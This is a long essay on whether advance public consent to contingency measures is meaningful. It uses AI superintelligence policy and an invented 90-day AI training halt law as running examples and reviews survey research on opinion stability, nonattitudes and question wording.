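# Public attention to hypothetical scenarios and the quality of advance consent

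## What advance consent is and how it can fail

Advance consent is agreement that people give now to a measure that a government will take only if a stated event, or contingency, occurs. A parliament may write quarantine powers into law years before an epidemic, or a minister may cite a poll as proof that the public would accept curfews after an attack. Governments ask early because there may be no time to ask once the event occurs. But the consent is nominal if a poll, vote or statute records people's agreement when they did not know, or did not weigh, what they were agreeing to.

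Some people doubt that governments should act so far ahead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, said in an interview published by Robert Wiblin that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", with the state responding to the people's impulses.

### The Superintelligence Statement

AI policy provides a recent and unusually explicit demand for public consent. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, released its Statement on Superintelligence. Nolan (2025), in *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’*, reported it that morning as an open letter from scientists, celebrities, policymakers and faith leaders. The statement is one sentence long, and Hardin (2026) gives it in full in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*.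 It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would remain until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and kept under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in".

By June 2026 the Future of Life Institute had counted 134,015 signatures. The demand has continued since its launch. The declaration in *Say No To Reckless AI*, from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, repeats both conditions. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in September 2026, Miotti (2026) urged governments to prohibit the technology now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

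The buy-in condition asks for consent in advance, since the public would have to agree before anyone had built a superintelligence or lived with one. The Statement doesn't specify which public must agree, how large a share of it must do so, or who would ask. Its supporters have read it in different ways. In a podcast debate with Ball, which Shapira reports in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, treated buy-in as a matter of whether "people even want it." *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by another signatory, seeks a global consensus on the grounds that everyone would share the risks. In a comment printed by Hardin, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who also signed, denied that the Statement was a ban "in the usual sense."

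How many people consent to superhuman AI depends on how consent is defined. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the institute's own poll of 2,000 American adults, counted people as "bought in" if they wanted companies to develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. It counted people as "not bought in" if they wanted it never, or only after someone had confirmed that it could be controlled and made safe. This second group was 64% of respondents, which Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* divides into 30% who said never and 34% who would wait for confirmation. The 34% are hard to classify because they reject development under present conditions but have already agreed to it on terms close to the Statement's own safety condition. Buy-in is 16% if they are counted as refusing and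 50% if they are counted as consenting in advance.

An interested party can also try to produce buy-in. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, recalled hearing there that the company needed to "sell the public on AGI" (AI with general, human-level ability) or people would not let it build AGI. The blogger thezvi quotes the remark in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and a reader commenting on the post asks whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, ever met the Statement's conditions. A standard for consent can be so high that no public will ever meet it, or so low that a good advertising campaign is enough.

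### Five tests, borrowed from medicine

Medical ethics has the most developed account of what makes consent valid. A US national commission set out the usual conditions in 1979 in the Belmont Report, a statement of research ethics that the US health department keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*. It divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. Researchers must disclose the procedure, its purpose, its risks and expected benefits and any alternative treatment, and must tell subjects that they may withdraw at any time. They must also make sure that subjects understand, using an oral or written test if necessary, and this duty grows with the seriousness of the risk. For consent to be voluntary, researchers must not use threats or improper rewards to obtain it.

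Philosophers argue more about whether a person also needs a real alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* discusses a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Some hold that his consent is not voluntary, because he has no decent alternative. But a rich patient who must take an unpleasant drug or die has no decent alternative either, and her doctor surely does nothing wrong in giving it to her. One answer is that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly narrows the person's options. This version applies well to public policy, where whoever writes the poll question or ballot paper decides what people may choose among.

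The analogy with medical consent is limited because a patient who refuses surgery does not get it, whereas a citizen who opposes a quarantine law must still obey it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that few people think a change in traffic rules needs each citizen's consent. The conditions for medical consent can be used to judge how good a public's agreement is, but not whether a government may act without it.

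An invented case makes this concrete. Suppose a law would let the government halt the training of AI systems for 90 days if a system crosses a defined capability threshold, and 60% of respondents in a poll say they support it. For that 60% to amount to more than nominal consent, five things should be true:

1. People know that the measure exists.
2. They understand roughly what it permits.
3. They give the same answer when someone asks them again.
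4. They choose among real alternatives.
5. They stand by the choice when the event comes.

Knowing that a measure exists plays the same role in public consent that disclosure plays in medical consent. A citizen can easily miss the 90-day law, whereas a patient almost certainly knows that someone has proposed an operation to her. Some of the 60% may have learned of the law from the pollster.

People can give valid consent with only a rough understanding of what they are agreeing to. In *Informed Consent*, Millum and Bromwich describe a standard view in research ethics on which consent is valid only if people understand what researchers had a duty to disclose, and they note that participants in clinical trials often understand it poorly. Bromwich and Millum (2013) had argued that consent can be valid without complete understanding. It would be odd to hold voters to a stricter rule than trial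 participants. A supporter of the 90-day law need not know how engineers measure capability, but she should know that the government could stop companies' work, that the halt would last about three months, and that a technical finding would trigger it even if nobody had yet been harmed.

Ball and Tegmark disagree partly about how much detail this takes. Ball objects that a ban would need a legal definition of superintelligence, which might cover systems that people want, such as one that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics. Tegmark replies, in an exchange that thezvi summarises, that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The reply is good when the public is endorsing a principle. It is weaker for the 90-day law, because the threshold determines whether the government uses its power next year or never, so two supporters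 with different thresholds in mind have in effect agreed to different laws.

Asking people the same question again separates settled views from passing answers, including nonattitudes, the survey researchers' term for answers from people who have no opinion on the matter. This requires interviewing the same people both times, because two polls can have the same total even if many people changed their answers. If 60% support the 90-day law in March and 60% support it in June, the share who said yes both times could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. It would be 20% if the 40% who withheld support in March all supported the law in June and an equal number of supporters stopped supporting it. It would be 36% if everyone answered at random each time, with a 60% chance of saying yes.

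Consent can also fail the test of real alternatives. A question that offers only the 90-day law or nothing will draw support from people who would prefer a licensing system, a permanent ban, or a halt that the legislature must first approve. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), for instance, found that a majority of likely voters preferred safe-deployment measures to either an outright ban or a laissez-faire approach. A yes-or-no question about a ban could not have revealed that preference.

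When people are asked for their consent, nobody can observe whether they will stand by their choice. Medicine offers two conflicting models. A patient may revoke her consent to an operation even after repeatedly agreeing to it, but she may also sign an advance directive that binds her future self. Suppose support for the 90-day law fell to 30% on the day a system crossed the threshold. Perhaps people had never understood what they would lose in a halt. Or perhaps a calm decision had given way under pressure, in which case the law was working as its supporters wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes experiences that people cannot comprehend beforehand because those experiences change what they know or value, and some emergencies may be like that.

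### Polls, referendums and statutes

People who claim that the public has consented in advance usually point to an opinion poll, a referendum or a statute passed by elected representatives. The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* reproduces the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's list of the elements of consent, which ends with deciding in favour of a plan and authorising it as two separate steps. People answering a poll can decide in favour of a plan, but their answers don't authorise it. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) nonetheless drew from its poll "a clear mandate for policymakers" to proceed cautiously.

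Polls also tend to give respondents the knowledge they should be testing for. Bryson Gillette described superhuman AI to its 2,000 respondents before asking about it. This was sensible, since people might otherwise have guessed at the term, but it meant that respondents had just read a description that the rest of the country had not. *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls* (Moore, 2011) calls such results hypothetical and argues that, at best, they predict what the public would think if everyone encountered the arguments in the same form.

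A more ambitious poll could first ask whether people had heard of the 90-day law and what they thought it allowed, then offer them several policies. It could question the same respondents again months later and once more after the event. It could also use a follow-up question, devised by Moore and a colleague at Gallup, about how upset people would be if the government did the opposite of what they had just said they wanted. Such a poll could meet all five tests, though only for the people in its sample.

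A referendum does authorise a measure. The campaign tells people that the measure exists and gives each side a reason to explain what it permits, though not necessarily to explain it fairly. The weak points are repetition and choice. People vote once, usually yes or no to a single text, so a voter who wants a 30-day halt must choose between 90 days and none. Voters also cannot withdraw their votes. They can show at the ballot box whether they still support the result only if someone calls another vote after the event.

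With a statute, legislators are best placed to pass the tests. They know that the bill exists, they can ask experts to explain the threshold, and they can change 90 days to 60. Drafting the bill forces them to write the definition that Ball asks for. An expiry date would make them decide again, and a power to end the halt early would let them reconsider when the event came. All of this can happen even if no voter has heard of the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that democracies delegate many decisions to representatives, while bioethicists usually disapprove of patients giving general consent to whatever the doctor thinks appropriate. An election can look uncomfortably like that kind of general consent, unless voters chose their representatives partly for how they would handle such an event, or can punish them afterwards for handling it badly.

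### Where the three positions part

Those who think most advance consent is nominal argue that people seldom think about events that have not happened, so they make up much of their answer on the spot. They would expect the 60% support for the 90-day law to shift with the wording of the question, and to shift again once people had to give something up because of the halt.

Others think people hold real opinions about such events, because they can judge an unfamiliar measure by their existing values and experience. They would read the 60% as a fairly lasting wish for caution about a dangerous technology, even among supporters who could not describe the threshold.

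A third camp thinks the public never needed to consent to the 90-day law in particular, because voters authorise representatives to prepare for contingencies, then judge the results at the next election.

Part of this disagreement is about what democracy requires, which surveys cannot settle, but much of the rest is about facts. If the public pays almost no attention to disasters before they happen, the 60% approval does not meet even the first condition for consent. If people approve a measure because they fear a terrible outcome, however unlikely, they may understand the measure well without having weighed it. The claim that people hold real opinions is credible only if their support persists when the question is reworded or more options are offered. People must also be able to predict reasonably well what they will want in an emergency, and then behave roughly as they said they would.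 If people give steadier answers after reading balanced material and discussing it, then ignorance was a large part of the problem and organised deliberation could be a remedy. Delegation depends on whether voters notice what their representatives have prepared for and hold them accountable for it. If voters do neither, a statute may reflect no more public thought than the poll did.

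## The case that most advance consent is nominal

Writers doubted that the public could meaningfully agree to policy before there was survey evidence for that doubt. Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that politics concerns a world too large and distant for citizens to see for themselves, so they respond to the pictures of it in their heads. In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter gave a reason why those pictures stay poor. He argued that people take care over choices at work or at home because they will feel the results, but one citizen's opinion on foreign policy changes nothing, so forming a good opinion is hardly worth the effort. Schumpeter also thought that politicians and advertisers largely manufacture the popular will. If he was right, when a minister cites public support for a future curfew, the government's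 own campaign may have produced that support.

Neither man knew how long individual people kept their opinions. To find out, someone had to ask the same people the same questions more than once.

### Converse's guessers

The University of Michigan's Survey Research Center interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. The political scientist Philip Converse built the modern sceptical case on the results in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). On a typical policy question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews, when ten in twenty would have done so by chance. Converse estimated from congressional votes that about eighteen congressmen in twenty would have kept their positions, though he had no repeated interviews with congressmen to check this.

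In *Nonattitudes*, a review of the debate that followed, Tom Smith (1981) explains why Converse rejected the idea that people had simply changed their minds. The totals for and against each policy hardly moved, so the people switching in one direction would have had to cancel out those switching in the other almost exactly. Answers given four years apart also agreed about as well as answers given two years apart. If a quarter of people really changed sides every two years, more than a third would be on the opposite side from where they started after four.

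Converse instead proposed a "black-and-white" model, in which some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else has none. Those without an opinion pick an answer at random each time they are asked, perhaps to be polite to the interviewer or to hide their ignorance.

For a question with two options, the model lets us estimate the share of respondents who are guessing. Suppose a share p of respondents has a fixed opinion and the others choose either option with equal probability at every interview. Half of those guessing will change their answer the second time, so the share of all respondents who switch is (1 − p)/2. The share with no opinion is therefore twice the switching rate. A switching rate of 25% would imply that half the public has no opinion, and the 35% rate on Converse's typical question would imply that 70% have none.

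Some of the steady answers are luck, too. When 25% of people switch, the 75% who repeat themselves include another 25% who guessed the same way twice. Converse could test this because he had a third round of interviews. The people who switched between 1956 and 1958 should all be guessers, so half of them should switch again by 1960. A third of those who didn't switch should be guessers, so about one in six of that group should switch by 1960. Converse ran the equivalent test with correlations. His model almost perfectly predicted the answers on whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, and came close on the other questions.

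The same switching rates also fit a less bleak picture. Suppose that nobody guesses, but everyone leans to one side and gives that answer about 85% of the time. A quarter will still switch between two interviews, and at the third interview half of the switchers and a sixth of the others will switch, as before. A fourth interview would reveal the difference. About 19% of people would divide their four answers evenly if half the public were guessing, against 9% if everyone leaned. Freeder, Lenz and Turney, in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”* (2019), cite analyses of four-interview panels by Jennifer Hill and Hanspeter Kriesi, whose results were closer to Converse's view than to the rival theory that people have steady opinions which surveys measure badly.

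The 25% in these examples is close to the typical switching rate reported in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* (Jenke and King, 2026), which found no sign that the rate had changed in at least 75 years. Its earliest case is a 1948 study of voters in Elmira, New York, where between 11% and 33% changed their reported vote choice within a month. Jenke and King also ran 53 surveys that asked an identical question twice in one sitting, with other questions in between, so respondents had no time to learn anything new. The switching rate in these surveys averaged 23%. In an earlier study with a similar design, none of the 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeated question.

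Under the doubling rule, 23% would mean that 46% of people have no opinion, but Jenke and King reject that reading. They think people are inconsistent by nature, even when they know what they want. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to vote for four offices on that basis alone. Everyone should have chosen A every time, but 45% did not. In addition, most of their surveys asked about pairs of invented candidates, so the 23% isn't really a figure for opinions on policy.

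Sceptics can give up the doubling rule and still cite the switching rate. They can also cite Jenke and King's finding that rushed respondents switched more often. Respondents given only two seconds per question switched about half the time, as they would if they were flipping a coin, while those given six seconds switched 26% of the time. With more than about ten seconds, the rate settled near 22%. Complicated questions also led to more switching. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, but 53% changed their answer to a long question about environmental regulation, although its seven-point scale also gave them more answers to choose from.

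### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Empty answers are easier to spot when a survey asks about something fictitious or almost unknown. George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" they had made up. Smith reports that 33% took a side. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser used two real bills so obscure that almost nobody could have known them, and between 26% and 31% of a national sample gave an opinion. Both teams found that only about one person in ten gave an opinion when the interviewer first offered the option of having none. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, found that a significant minority of the British public would also evaluate policy issues that didn't exist.

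Most respondents admitted that they didn't know, but a third gave an answer when they didn't have to. In an ordinary poll, those answers would have looked like anyone else's.

Many of them reasoned sensibly from a real preference, but about a law they had imagined. One of Schuman and Presser's bills, the Monetary Control Act, dealt with bank regulation. Respondents who wanted lower inflation often supported it because they took it for a law against inflation.

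This kind of error matters more for advance consent than coin-flipping does. A pollster can detect coin-flipping by asking the same people again, because many will change their answers. But someone who supports the Monetary Control Act because its name suggests it would curb inflation will probably support it again next month, since she will still dislike inflation, and the pollster will record a stable opinion. A switching rate can therefore overstate how many people have no views and still miss people who have misunderstood the question.

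People also give opinions on real issues without knowing much about them. In a Gallup survey that Smith describes, 96% had an opinion on how important it was to balance the federal budget, although 25% didn't know whether the budget was balanced and another 8% wrongly thought it was. Only 3% knew roughly how large the deficit was. Such ignorance doesn't always make an opinion worthless. As Smith points out, a free-market conservative can oppose a higher minimum wage on principle without knowing what the wage is. A sceptic would answer that the conservative's opinion is about government, and that the pollster has recorded it as an opinion about the minimum wage.

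### Too many reasons instead of none

Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, found that when an interviewer invited people to talk about an issue, almost everyone had something relevant to say, including most of the least informed. If Converse's guessers had no thoughts on most issues, people should have had little to say. Zaller and Feldman treated his model as an extreme case and looked for another cause of unstable answers.

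Zaller and Feldman set out their explanation in full five years later, in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They use "considerations" to mean reasons for favouring one side of an issue over the other. Most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues, but only some come to mind when an interviewer asks a question. Which ones come to mind is partly chance, but people are more likely to recall those they have thought about recently. They then average whatever has come to mind and choose the answer that fits. Someone in a hurry may have only one consideration to go on.

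If 80% of the considerations a woman holds about a policy favour it, and she answers with the first that occurs to her, she will say yes 80% of the time and change her answer between two interviews 32% of the time. If three come to mind independently and she goes with the majority, she will change her answer only about 19% of the time. People who think more about politics should therefore give steadier answers, even if their considerations are just as mixed as everyone else's.

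Zaller and Feldman used a survey that interviewed 457 Americans in May 1987, and 360 of them again in June, about government job guarantees, aid to black Americans and the level of government services. Half were asked, right after answering each question, what had gone through their minds. Between 36% and 48% of this group showed some sign of conflict, depending on the issue. The other half had to think about the main ideas in each question before answering, and about 75% of them showed some conflict. In the group that explained their answers afterwards, people whose remarks all favored the same side gave the same answer in both months about 90% of the time. People whose remarks were evenly balanced did so little more than half the time, though there were only a handful of them on each issue.

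In May, one respondent, a teacher, wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and didn't mention schools. The teacher seemed sure both times. This was common. Signs of conflict within one interview hardly predicted who would change their answer in the next, so most people who switched probably didn't know they were divided.

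The wording and order of survey questions can also bring considerations to mind. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman describe, 37% of Americans said they would let communist reporters into the United States. The figure was 73% among those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, because that question had made them think about fairness.

This account is more damaging to advance consent than Converse's. It can hold even when people mean what they say and have thought about it for a moment. But if their answers depend on which few considerations happen to be in mind, a poll taken in a quiet month reflects different considerations from those an emergency would bring to mind.

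### Borrowing an opinion from a party

Some people do keep the same opinions for years, and Freeder and colleagues wanted to know who they are. They used surveys that interviewed the same Americans or Britons at least twice and asked for both their own opinions and the positions of the parties or candidates. Respondents who put the two sides in the right order on an issue in both interviews counted as knowing what Converse called "what goes with what".

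This knowledge predicted stability much better than general political knowledge did. Freeder and colleagues combined answers to four economic questions into one score, which should reduce the noise from clumsy wording. The correlation between people's earlier and later scores averaged 0.82 among those who placed the parties correctly on all four questions and 0.34 among those who got all four wrong. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone had kept the same relative position.

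But on most issues, the views of people who knew their party's position and disagreed with it still fluctuated widely. Freeder and colleagues first estimated that roughly 25% to 50% of Americans had at least moderately stable views on these issues. They lowered the estimate to between 20% and 40% because only 70% to 80% of people who know their party's position on an issue agree with it.

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels reject the common view of elections, which they call the "folk theory" of democracy, that citizens form views on policy and judge politicians by them. They argue that voters mostly choose parties out of group loyalty and then take their policy views from the party. Achen's support is notable because he was one of Converse's main critics in 1975. Freeder and colleagues agree that their own results don't fit the folk theory, but they don't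 claim to know whether people's party shapes their policy views or the reverse. Someone who cares deeply about abortion, for example, may pick a party because of it and therefore know where that party stands.

The estimate also depends on the issue and the country. Most of the data concerns economic policy. Even people who couldn't place the parties had fairly stable views on abortion and on busing children to desegregate schools. In Britain in the mid-1990s, when the parties were further apart, about 60% of the public seemed to have stable views, without adjusting for people who disagreed with their party.

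### Events that have not happened

Apart from those about invented laws and candidates, most questions in this research concerned policies that governments had already adopted or were debating at the time. None of these researchers set out to study consent to a measure that depends on a future event, so sceptics have to extrapolate from the findings. They have good reasons to expect such consent to be even weaker.

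People have no experience of the hypothetical event. Converse found that answers were less stable on subjects further from daily life. Views on school desegregation and guaranteed jobs were more stable than views on foreign aid. The least stable answers were about the government's role in housing and utilities, an issue that the typical citizen, Converse wrote, "has never thought about before and will never think about again" outside an interview. A law for an event that may never happen is further from daily life than any of these issues.

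Politicians also have little reason to fight over a power that may never be used, so most voters have no party position to learn. If stable opinions come mainly from knowing and sharing a party's position, few people will form them in advance. When the event comes, the parties will probably take sides, and many voters who approved the measure earlier will find that their party opposes it.

Respondents also lose nothing by answering. Schumpeter's citizen at least lives under the policies he neglects to think about, but a respondent who approves a curfew for some future attack gives up no evenings by saying so and can move on to the next question in a few seconds. Jenke and King's results suggest that answers given that quickly are worth little.

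These reasons apply more to some contingencies than to others. Most adults remember the Covid-19 restrictions, and parties have taken positions on terrorism for decades. The sceptics' case is strongest where the event is new, the measure is technical and the parties have said little.

### The 90-day law and the "upset" question

The previous section's invented law for a 90-day halt to AI training fits that description well. Suppose that 60% of respondents support it in a poll, and that 25% of respondents switch sides when the pollster asks again. If Converse was right, half the public is guessing and contributes 25 points to each side. That leaves 35% of the public who firmly support the law and 15% who firmly oppose it. Supporters still lead by 20 points, but only about a third of the public has really agreed to the law.

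Even that depends on the guesses dividing evenly. People who know nothing about the law may hear "halt" and "threshold", assume it is a safety measure and say yes, just as others supported the Monetary Control Act. If half the public has no opinion and 70% of that half say yes, the poll will still show 60% support, although firm supporters and firm opponents each make up 25% of the public. The switching rate would be 21% instead of 25%, a difference that a small survey could easily miss.

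On Zaller and Feldman's account, few people are guessing, but the 60% support is no more likely to last. A supporter questioned in March may think of runaway machines and companies she doesn't trust. If a system crosses the threshold in June, the news may be about falling share prices and a foreign competitor that hasn't stopped. She could then oppose the halt as sincerely as she supported it in March, and like the teacher, she might not notice that she had changed sides.

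Pollsters can partly remedy this by asking a follow-up question about how upset people would be if the opposite happened. In a poll of New Yorkers on the city's plan for more bicycle lanes, Moore asked supporters how upset they would be if the city added no lanes, and opponents how upset they were that it was adding them. He counted anyone who was "not too" or "not at all" upset as having no real opinion. This left supporters and opponents roughly equal, with most of the public in neither group. Two other polls at about the same time didn't ask the follow-up, and they showed overwhelming support for the lanes, with only 6% or 7% of people having no view.

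Suppose the same follow-up showed that half the supporters of the 90-day law wouldn't be upset if it failed, and that half its opponents wouldn't be upset if it passed. Then 30% of the public would want the law, 20% would want to stop it, and 50% would accept either result. Accepting a law is a kind of permission, and a government might reasonably take some comfort from it. But the same people would also accept having no such law, so a minister couldn't fairly say that 60% of the public had asked for it.

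Moore's cut-off is rather strict, since people can prefer one policy without being upset when they get the other. The method also suits bicycle lanes better than contingencies. New Yorkers could see the new lanes and knew whether they minded them, but supporters of the 90-day law would have to imagine how they would feel without the law during an event they had never experienced. Their answers to the follow-up question could therefore be as unreliable as the support it was meant to check.

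## The case that people hold real opinions about events that have not happened

People can hold a firm opinion and still answer the same survey question differently two years later if the question is vague. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) reanalysed the interviews that had led Converse to conclude that much of the public was guessing. He attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions and answer categories.

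Converse's least stable question shows how this could happen. As Smith records, interviewers asked whether the government should "leave things like electric power and housing for private businessmen to handle". Someone who wanted public power stations and private housebuilding could not answer accurately. She might have agreed in 1956 while thinking of houses and disagreed in 1958 while thinking of power stations, without changing her views on either.

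Converse replied that the questions were easy enough to understand, and that the same team had written reliable questions on other subjects. But Achen points out in a footnote that the simple wording given to voters made the questions hard to answer, so Converse had to revise them for congressmen.

### Two explanations for one switching rate

A quarter of people can switch sides between two interviews even if nobody is guessing. Suppose everyone has an opinion on a yes-or-no question but misreports it with probability *e* at each interview. A person's two answers differ if exactly one is a mistake, which happens with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). If 25% of people switch, *e* is 14.6%.

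Only a fourth interview can tell this public from one in which half the people guess.

| Answers over four interviews | Half the public guesses | Everyone misreports 14.6% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Same side all four times | 56.25% | 53.1% |
| Three on one side, one on the other | 25% | 37.5% |
| Two on each side | 18.75% | 9.4% |

Six of the sixteen possible sequences of four coin tosses have two heads and two tails, so 37.5% of the guessers, or 18.75% of the public, should split their answers evenly. Someone with an opinion splits evenly only by making exactly two mistakes, which has a probability of 6*e*²(1 − *e*)², or 9.4%. A panel of 1,000 people should therefore have about 188 even splits if half of them are guessing and about 94 if they all have opinions.

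Results from the real four-interview panels mentioned in the previous section were closer to Converse's prediction. That is evidence against the assumption that everyone makes mistakes equally often, but few people would defend that assumption. Someone who guesses has an error rate of 50%, so once error rates can vary from person to person, the two models are extremes of the same range. The useful question is then whose answers are unreliable.

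*What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (Zaller, 2012) describes Achen's test of whether people answer inconsistently because the questions are flawed or because they lack opinions. If the questions are the cause, people who follow politics closely should be about as inconsistent as everyone else, but if a lack of opinions is the cause, inconsistency should be concentrated among those who pay little attention. Achen found that political sophistication made almost no difference. Later researchers with better data have usually found that it explains some but not all of the inconsistency.

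Zaller cites interviews that asked Americans in 1990 and again in 1992 whether government should provide more services or fewer. About 54% gave the same or a similar answer both times, 17% moved substantially, and 21% had an opinion in one interview but not the other. The rest had no opinion either time. Stable opinions were much more common among the best informed.

Alwin and Krosnick (1991), in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement*, also linked unreliable answers to both respondents and questions. They estimated the reliability of 96 attitude questions from five national panels. People with less schooling gave less reliable answers. Answers tended to be more reliable when questions offered more options and labelled them in words. The questions also covered different topics, so Alwin and Krosnick couldn't be sure how much of the difference was due to question design.

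If Achen is right that people change their answers because the question is too vague to capture their opinions, then they do have opinions, but a minister who cites the poll result still doesn't know what they agreed to.

### Averaging many questions

Zaller compares a bad survey question to a bathroom scale that is randomly wrong by 20 or 30 pounds. One remedy is to average many readings. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, did this by combining people's answers to many questions within a broad area, such as economic policy or traditional morality. Preferences then looked considerably more stable and coherent, and the differences between well-informed and poorly informed people shrank.

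A simplified calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose answers to a single question have a correlation of 0.4 between two interviews, which is within the range Converse found, and every question in the set measures the same unchanging attitude with independent errors. The correlation between the averages of *k* questions is then 0.4*k*/(0.6 + 0.4*k*), which is 0.77 for five questions and 0.93 for twenty. The correlation rises because averaging cancels out most of the error, not because anyone's opinions have become firmer.

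*Static Stability and Evolving Constraint* supports the same conclusion with a different statistical method. It reports surprisingly stable preferences across many policy areas in American panel surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s. Zaller, whose own theory emphasizes that opinions are unsettled, accepts that correcting for measurement error makes attitudes look much more stable.

But averaging a person's answers can hide real opinions as well as mistakes. Suppose a woman answers ten questions about AI policy and is cautious on nine, but opposes any halt to training because she thinks it would help foreign companies. Her average correctly shows that she is cautious, but it hides her objection to a halt, just as it would hide a wrongly ticked box. If she answers the same way next year, her score will be stable, and anyone who takes it as support for a halt will be wrong both times. Evidence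 that people have stable general values therefore doesn't show that they have a stable view of one particular measure, and a government asking for advance consent usually has one measure in mind.

### When individual errors cancel

Pollsters can also average across people. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, collected 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked more than once between 1935 and the late 1980s. On 58% of them, the public's overall answer moved by less than 6 percentage points. Of 173 questions asked often enough to reveal rapid swings back and forth, only 31 showed any.

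Steady totals alone do not refute Converse, who relied on them himself. If the same share of the public answers at random every year, the totals will hardly change. Page and Shapiro's better evidence is that many totals are lopsided. In September 2002, for instance, Gallup found that 79% of Americans favoured invading Iraq if other countries took part and 18% were opposed. If guessers divided evenly, they could have made up at most 18% of the sample on each side, or 36% in total.

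When the totals did move, Page and Shapiro could nearly always find a sensible reason. Support for a military response tended to rise after reports of an attack on American forces or allies, and support for spending on the space programme fell in recessions. They concluded that the public as a whole generally responds to events as a reasonable citizen with typical American values would, given the available information. If so, the public's reaction to an event that hasn't happened may be fairly predictable, even if many individual answers are not.

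In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, Althaus traces the fullest statements of the statistical argument to Page and Shapiro's later book and to work by Converse in 1990. If 500 people in a sample of 1,000 guess, about 250 will say yes and 250 no, and each count will rarely be off by more than about 22. The guesses almost cancel out, so whichever side leads among people with opinions will usually lead in the poll.

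Errors in individual answers cancel out in a large poll only if they do not favor one side. Suppose the public is evenly divided over a proposed curfew, and every news outlet wrongly reports that it would last one night. If a fifth of the opponents change their answer as a result, a poll will show 60% support. Interviewing 100,000 people instead of 1,000 would make that figure more precise but would not remove the effect of the false report.

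Page and Shapiro thought the danger was greatest in foreign affairs, where journalists depend on officials who often try to control or distort information. Journalists are similarly dependent on insiders in many emergencies. If an AI system crosses a dangerous threshold, for example, the only people who have seen the test results may work for its developer or the government.

Errors can also be skewed in one direction without any deception. Althaus argues that polls can over-represent the opinions of well-informed social groups, because some groups know much more about politics than others. He adds that, by Page and Shapiro's logic, the public's views on how many missiles nuclear deterrence needs would be as sensible as its views on school prayer. That is hard to believe, which should worry anyone who wants the public to endorse a technical threshold.

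### Latent opinion

Politicians often care more about what voters will think later than about what they think now. The political scientist V. O. Key called these future views "latent opinion", which polls may miss but which is likely to emerge and become important. Zaller's example is John F. Kennedy, who believed in 1963 that voters would remove him from office if he let South Vietnam fall to communism. Polls did not show that voters felt so strongly, but Kennedy acted as if they did.

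A survey about Saudi Arabia comes closer to advance consent. In 1988 only 18% of Americans said that the United States should send troops if necessary to defend the country from an Iranian attack. Less than two years later Iraq invaded Kuwait, which borders Saudi Arabia, and more than 75% favoured sending troops to defend the Saudis. Zaller thinks people in 1988 couldn't predict how they would feel in a crisis. He suggests that earlier crises were a more reliable guide, when voters had tended to want aggressive responses to foreign threats and to punish politicians who seemed weak.

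Sceptics can take this case to show that the advance poll was worthless, while their opponents can argue that Americans had a real and lasting disposition to resist aggression, which the poll failed to measure. The comparison isn't exact, because the attacker in the 1988 question was Iran and the question didn't mention that a neighbouring country would already have fallen.

Politicians may trust their sense of latent opinion even when it conflicts with polls. In the same Gallup survey of September 2002, only 38% favoured invading Iraq if the United States had to act alone. President George W. Bush wanted Congress to authorise unilateral action, and based on that result a vote against him should have been safe. Yet a Democratic strategist told the *Washington Post* that every House Democrat in a tough race planned to vote for Bush's resolution. Zaller infers that, despite the polls, they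 expected voters to punish opposition to the war.

Politicians who feared a latent public opinion may have been right, but their fear doesn't prove that the opinion existed. Acting on such a fear usually prevents anyone from finding out. Kennedy never let South Vietnam fall, so voters never showed whether they would have forgiven him for it. Zaller admits that historical judgement can mislead, just as polls can.

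Latent opinion also falls short of consent. A government may correctly predict that people will approve of a curfew after an attack, but that doesn't mean people have agreed to one. The prediction is a reason to prepare a curfew, and perhaps to ask people about it properly.

### Consenting to a principle

The strongest case that people hold real opinions about events that have not happened requires only that they hold relevant values. Bond (2022), in *Ascertaining True Attitudes in Survey Research*, distinguishes attitudes from values, which are general moral orientations that do not concern any particular object. Someone who has never heard of a capability threshold may still believe firmly that people should keep control of AI. On this view, she can authorise that principle in advance and let others decide how to apply it.

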